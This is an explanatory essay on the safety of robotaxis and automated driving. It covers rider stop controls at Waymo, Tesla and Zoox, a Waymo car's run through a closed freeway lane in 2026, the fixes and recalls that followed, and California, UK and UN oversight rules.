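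A Level 3 car can warn the driver only about problems that its software detects. It can predict the end of a mapped freeway and can usually detect a dead sensor. But if it classifies a truck as an overhead sign with high confidence, it may give no warning, and the driver may be reading a book, which Level 3 allows. Level 3 therefore deals well with limits that the car can detect, but it gives less protection against undetected errors than an attentive Level 2 driver does. Makers can reduce that risk by restricting the system to simple conditions, such as slow freeway traffic.

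### Letting the computer supervise the driver

Another approach is to have the human drive while the computer monitors. In a simulator experiment with 91 people, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested versions of this idea. A camera tracked the driver's eyes, and the automation took control only when the driver was distracted. The researchers suggested not telling drivers when the backup was active, to keep them from relying on it.

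Automatic emergency braking, which is already common, is a simpler form of the same arrangement. It leaves the driving to a person and acts only when a collision is imminent. IIHS has found that cars with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning have about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without them. Boredom can't impair the computer's monitoring, and the driver stays in practice. But the driver still has to do all the driving, which people buy Full Self-Driving to avoid.

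## Passengers without controls and who watches for them

Unlike a driver supervising an assistance system, a passenger in a robotaxi has no duty to watch the road and no way to steer or brake. If the car does something alarming, the passenger can ask it to pull over, call the company's staff or, once it has stopped, get out.

### What a passenger can press

Waymo's *In-car features* describes a "Pull over" button in the app and on the car's screen, along with a Support button. Riders can also adjust the seats and windows, but all other driving and vehicle controls are off-limits. Waymo's cars have a steering wheel, but according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*, the ride stops if anyone touches it or tries to sit in the driver's seat.

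Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no wheel or pedals. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), riders can press the Stop button on the ceiling to request that the car pull over, which also connects them to staff. The door lever is the nearest thing to a brake. Pulling it all the way up releases the door and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, although at highway speed the car might pull over instead. Tesla reserves the lever for immediate danger and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause a fatal accident.

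Zoox's robotaxi has seats at both ends, so some riders travel backward. According to Zoox's September 2025 *Rider Manual*, when a rider presses "Pull Over," staff speak to the rider to confirm the request. An overhead emergency button calls Zoox's staff, not 911, and the call may take a moment to connect.

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling over | Button on the screen or in the app | Button on the screen, in the app or on the ceiling | Button on the screen, then a voice check by staff |
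| Stopping in the lane | No control described | Door lever, pulled fully up | No control described |
| Reaching staff | Screen or app | Screen, phone or ceiling button | Screen, phone or overhead button |
| After an unexpected stop | Stay belted and contact staff | Stay inside unless told otherwise | Stay belted until the car moves or staff call |

After a collision, Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* advises riders to get out and move somewhere safe if they can.

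Whichever of these controls a rider uses, the software still determines where and how the car stops. That usually makes sense, because the software monitors the traffic behind and the rider may not. But the software may be what is failing. A car that has not recognized that a lane is closed could keep driving in it while searching for a good place to pull over.

When Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor and had a "Stop in Lane" button, which was quicker than the riders' controls. Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features* reports that riders had only Pull Over and Support. Teslarati describes a monitor pressing "Stop in Lane" when a delivery truck ahead began to park and the car seemed to have trouble responding.

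### A ride along Highway 101

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo to their home in San Francisco. After about five minutes on Highway 101, they reached a construction zone, according to *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026). The lanes were merging and other cars were pushing in from all sides. BroBible's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police* quotes a post in which the passenger recalls a voice telling them to keep their seat belts on. He thought it might be a remote operator, though it could have been a recording.

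The car tried to merge, failed, drove through the cones and sped up. Slade recalled signs, flashing lights and what looked like trucks ahead. A highway patrol car chased it, with somebody shouting "Stop Waymo." Slade said the car was going 70 miles per hour. In an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he said that nobody was answering the couple's call and that he could not climb into the driver's seat. It is unclear whether the couple also pressed the pull-over button.

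The fast stretch lasted about 20 seconds, according to News Times' *20 seconds of terror* (2026). The car then left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighborhood, where a Waymo representative came on the line. She said it had looked stressful and asked whether they wanted to continue the trip. They did not, and Slade took an Uber home. Waymo offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each.

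The speed is Slade's estimate, but the rest fits Waymo's account of that day. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, identifies the ride as one of the seven entries into closed lanes that Waymo reported for May 18. Waymo has told riders that its cars recognize police sirens and lights and pull over as appropriate. This car may have been looking for a safe place to do that, but it stopped only after taking a freeway exit.

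A real stop button would have helped somewhat. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 2,050 feet in 20 seconds. If Slade had needed five seconds to understand what was happening and press the button, and the car had then braked firmly at 3 meters per second squared, it would have stopped after about 1,050 feet, roughly half that distance. A closed lane is also a fairly safe place to stop because little ordinary traffic is following, but in the next lane the button would have stopped the car in front of drivers going at freeway speed.

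### Passengers as a safeguard

People riding in a self-driving car, like passengers on a plane, are not a reliable last line of defense. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, Marcus wrote in 2023 from a seat on a 747 that he liked having a human crew as well as an autopilot. Airline pilots have training, instruments, controls and a duty to pay attention. Their passengers have none of these, and no airline counts on them to notice a fault in the autopilot.

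The best case for relying on robotaxi passengers to spot errors is that they are in the car and can notice obvious ones. InsideEVs describes a Tesla robotaxi that kept driving in loops. The safety monitor in the front seat did nothing, so the customer called support after the sixth loop. The first agent agreed that the car was failing to make progress, and a second agent stopped the car one loop later. A call like this reaches staff even if the software has not sent a request for help. Zoox tells riders to be observant and to report close calls or odd behavior immediately.

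But a duty placed on riders cannot help when the car is empty, and Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without passengers. No one was riding in the cars that hit the child in Santa Monica, drove into the flood in San Antonio, struck the utility pole in Phoenix and passed the school bus in Austin in January 2026.

When a robotaxi has passengers, they may be unable to supervise it. Robotaxis are useful partly because they carry people who should not drive, such as those who are drunk or blind. Tesla bars children under 13 from the Cybercab, but Zoox's instructions cover children in booster seats. Deaf riders would also find it hard to use a warning system that depended on a phone call. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes a partial solution, in which the car's screens show spoken trip updates as text.

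A sober adult in the front seat is not much better able to notice a mistake. The Cybercab's screen shows the route's progress and the arrival time, but not whether the software has recognized a row of cones. Good trips also lead people to trust the car too much. In the Volvo test, half an hour of faultless driving had this effect on many drivers, even though they had a wheel, a brake and instructions to supervise. A regular robotaxi rider has none of those and may have had hundreds of faultless trips.

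Making passengers responsible for a car they cannot control would also shift blame onto them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely influence.

### What the software could do with a press

If a stop button always worked immediately, even sensible riders would press it far more often when there was no real danger than when there was. Waymo makes over a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Suppose one trip in 100,000 includes a dangerous error that a rider could notice, riders press the button on 90 percent of those trips, and one ordinary trip in 1,000 worries somebody enough to press it. In a million trips, riders would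 press the button about 1,009 times, but only nine times because of real danger.

After a press, the chance of danger would therefore be 0.9 percent. With the invented penalties used earlier for the car's own alarms, slowing down is worthwhile above 0.1 percent and hard braking only above 9 percent. So the car should slow down and connect a staff member who can see the road, but not brake hard.

A press is 900 times as likely on a dangerous trip as on an ordinary one, so it becomes much more useful when the software already estimates some chance of danger. If the software put the chance that the car was in a closed lane at 5 percent, a press would raise that to about 98 percent, and stopping would clearly be right. The real increase would be smaller, since a messy merge can frighten riders even when the car is handling it correctly. Still, using presses this way would let passengers contribute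 what they notice without making them responsible for the driving.

Stopping is most useful at low speed, when a fault is continuing and nothing is close behind. An emergency stop by a rider is dangerous in the same places as one by the car itself, such as on a railway crossing. Stopping can also make things worse when the threat is outside the car, because a rider trying to get away from someone beside it needs the car to move. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* points out that nearly all of a rider's tools are indirect.

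The companies can watch riders quite closely. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that police in San Mateo, California, took two teenagers from a Waymo after the company reported suspected criminal activity. In WHYY's article of the same title, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror. The comparison works for noticing damage such as slashed seats, but a taxi driver can also hear a passenger shouting to stop.

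### The company's safety committees

The operator has the first duty to catch a fault, since it has the recordings and can change the software. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews events and can restrict where the cars drive. A separate Safety Board decides on recalls.

According to Waymo's June 2026 filing with NHTSA, the committee began meeting about cars entering closed lanes on April 20, nine days after the first entry and one day after the next five. The restrictions and changes that followed did not prevent seven entries in the Bay Area on May 18. The board took up the issue on June 1, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later.

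Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have begun investigating on April 11. He counts this as the third time Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents. The first two involved floods and school buses. He says all three recalls came only after prominent news stories, but concedes that this does not prove the coverage caused them.

A car that drives past a closure sign into a work zone has made a serious error even if nobody is there, and the rest of the fleet runs similar software. Grounding a fleet after every strange event would be unreasonable, but one event like this is enough reason to search the fleet's recordings for similar events and to keep the cars away from similar closures in the meantime. Keeping them away is hard, and Koopman doubts that any company can track all the hazards on real roads in real time.

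### California's new powers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need to operate in the state. Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke these permits, and it had acted against just two companies, according to the State Assembly's paper. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Because of a tiny rounding error, the software registered the car's position as lost and shut itself off. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds, less than the 2.7 seconds that drivers need on average to take over.

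In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck, the DMV did not want to stop the service entirely, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. It suspended Cruise's permits two months later, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

New rules adopted on April 28, 2026 let California regulators restrict a self-driving service without ending it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the department can now limit the number of cars, their speed, and where and in what weather they drive. It used this kind of power on November 11 to bar Waymo from freeways while letting it continue to serve ordinary streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both Waymo's deployment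 permit and its driverless testing permit.

The order came within a week of the entries near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates them to November 5, six days before the order. If they were instead the three entries that Waymo reported for November 9, the order came two days after them.

Since July 1, 2026, police have also been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law and there is no driver to ticket. The company must respond within 72 hours, or pass the notice to the DMV within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. That would greatly help a blocked fire engine, but it would have been too slow for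 the officers chasing Slade's car, whose run lasted about 20 seconds.

### Errors that fit no reporting category

The DMV used to learn about stalled robotaxis from social media and the news. Companies must now report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver to move it. They must also report mileage, crashes and, for cars under a testing permit, hard braking.

A car that drives smoothly through a closed lane and leaves by the next exit fits none of these categories, because it has not crashed, got stuck or braked hard. The DMV would probably hear of it only if a police officer, road worker or passenger reported it, or the company volunteered the information.

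Federal crash reports have the same gap. Companies sent NHTSA reports of 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, but Waymo's 13 closed-lane entries that spring involved no collision. Recall law is better suited to such errors because a defect can count as a safety risk before anyone has been hurt, but in practice the company usually has to find and describe the defect. Passengers can file complaints with NHTSA, which can open an investigation if it receives a number of similar ones, but it does not handle individual disputes.

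According to Koopman, only one of the 13 entries had attracted wide attention before the recall filing revealed the rest. If that share were typical, outsiders would on average hear about such a fault around its 13th occurrence. This is a guess based on a single fault, but it suggests that outsiders are much better at forcing a response to a known problem than at discovering a rare one.

The time from the first known event to a finished repair has also varied a lot.

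| Fault in Waymo's cars | First known event | Software installed fleetwide | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | December 11, 2023 | January 12, 2024 | 32 days |
| Gates and chains | December 2022 | Late December 2024 | About two years |
| Stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 56 days |
| Closed freeway lanes | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 79 days |

These times are short by car industry standards but long for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The last two repairs also did not end the problem.

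### Drivers, users-in-charge and passengers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible when a car drives itself. A "user-in-charge" is a person in the car who is in a position to control it while an authorized system is driving. Prosecutors generally cannot charge that person over how the system drives, but the person must take over after a valid request from the system. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, everyone on board is a passenger and a licensed operator must oversee the trip. In both cases, an authorized company is responsible for how the system drives.

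Under these rules, Slade would have been a passenger with no responsibility for how the car drove. George McGee, who dropped his phone in Key Largo while using Autopilot, would still have been a driver, because Autopilot was only driver assistance. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

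The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, record safety data, and monitor and report how their cars perform in use. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but said they were a beginning and did not prove that the technology is safe. The United States supported the rules but does not apply UN vehicle regulations directly, so NHTSA and the states still regulate American robotaxis.

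Waymo may well meet the standard of a competent human driver if regulators average over all its driving. If they apply the standard to each kind of situation, a fleet that keeps entering closed lanes fails, however few people it injures. In Moneywise's *'We're going to die right here in the Waymo'*, Koopman favors the stricter reading, pointing out that anyone who regularly drove into floods or past school buses would count as a poor driver, even without a crash.

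### Fewer injuries and unfamiliar risks

The main ethical argument for robotaxis is that they prevent injuries, so delaying them means more people are hurt. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modeled several decades of traffic deaths. They found that releasing cars only 10 percent safer than the average driver usually saved more lives than waiting until the cars were nearly perfect, partly because the cars improved with use.

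The objection is that the remaining risks are of a new kind, and the people exposed to them cannot control them. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists alongside the reduction in ordinary risks. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times as great when they are voluntary. Later researchers questioned the figure, but many studies have found that people fear a risk more when it is unfamiliar or outside their control.

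Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) surveyed residents of Tianjin, China, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before people found them acceptable. In another study, Liu and colleagues found that people judged a crash more severe when a self-driving car caused it than when a human did, even though the harm was the same. But when Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control and both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more.

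Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that Americans demand such high safety partly because they consider themselves better drivers than average. This belief is often vanity, but most drivers can in fact be safer than average. If a fifth of drivers cause 60 percent of crashes, the other four-fifths cause 40 percent, so their crash rate is half the average. A robotaxi 20 percent safer than average would then reduce total crashes if everybody switched to it, but four out of five people would be safer driving themselves. With Waymo's 68 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes, even the careful majority in this example would be safer in the robotaxi.

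These surveys asked about hypothetical cars and crashes, and most participants had probably never ridden in a robotaxi. They show what people say they would accept, which may change once the cars are familiar. They don't establish what people ought to accept. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and being killed by one is no better because the danger is familiar.

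Fewer injuries seem a good enough reason to let the service operate, but they are a much weaker reason to keep driving despite a known fault, because the company can often avoid the fault and keep most of the benefit. Staying off freeways has a drawback, since some riders would make the trip with a human driver instead, but the cars could still serve every other street. The risk also falls partly on road workers, who never chose to ride, and passengers can only weigh the risks they know about. Waymo's committee had been reviewing closed-lane entries for four weeks when Slade and his fiancée got into their car, and the public did not learn of the April cases until the recall filing in June.
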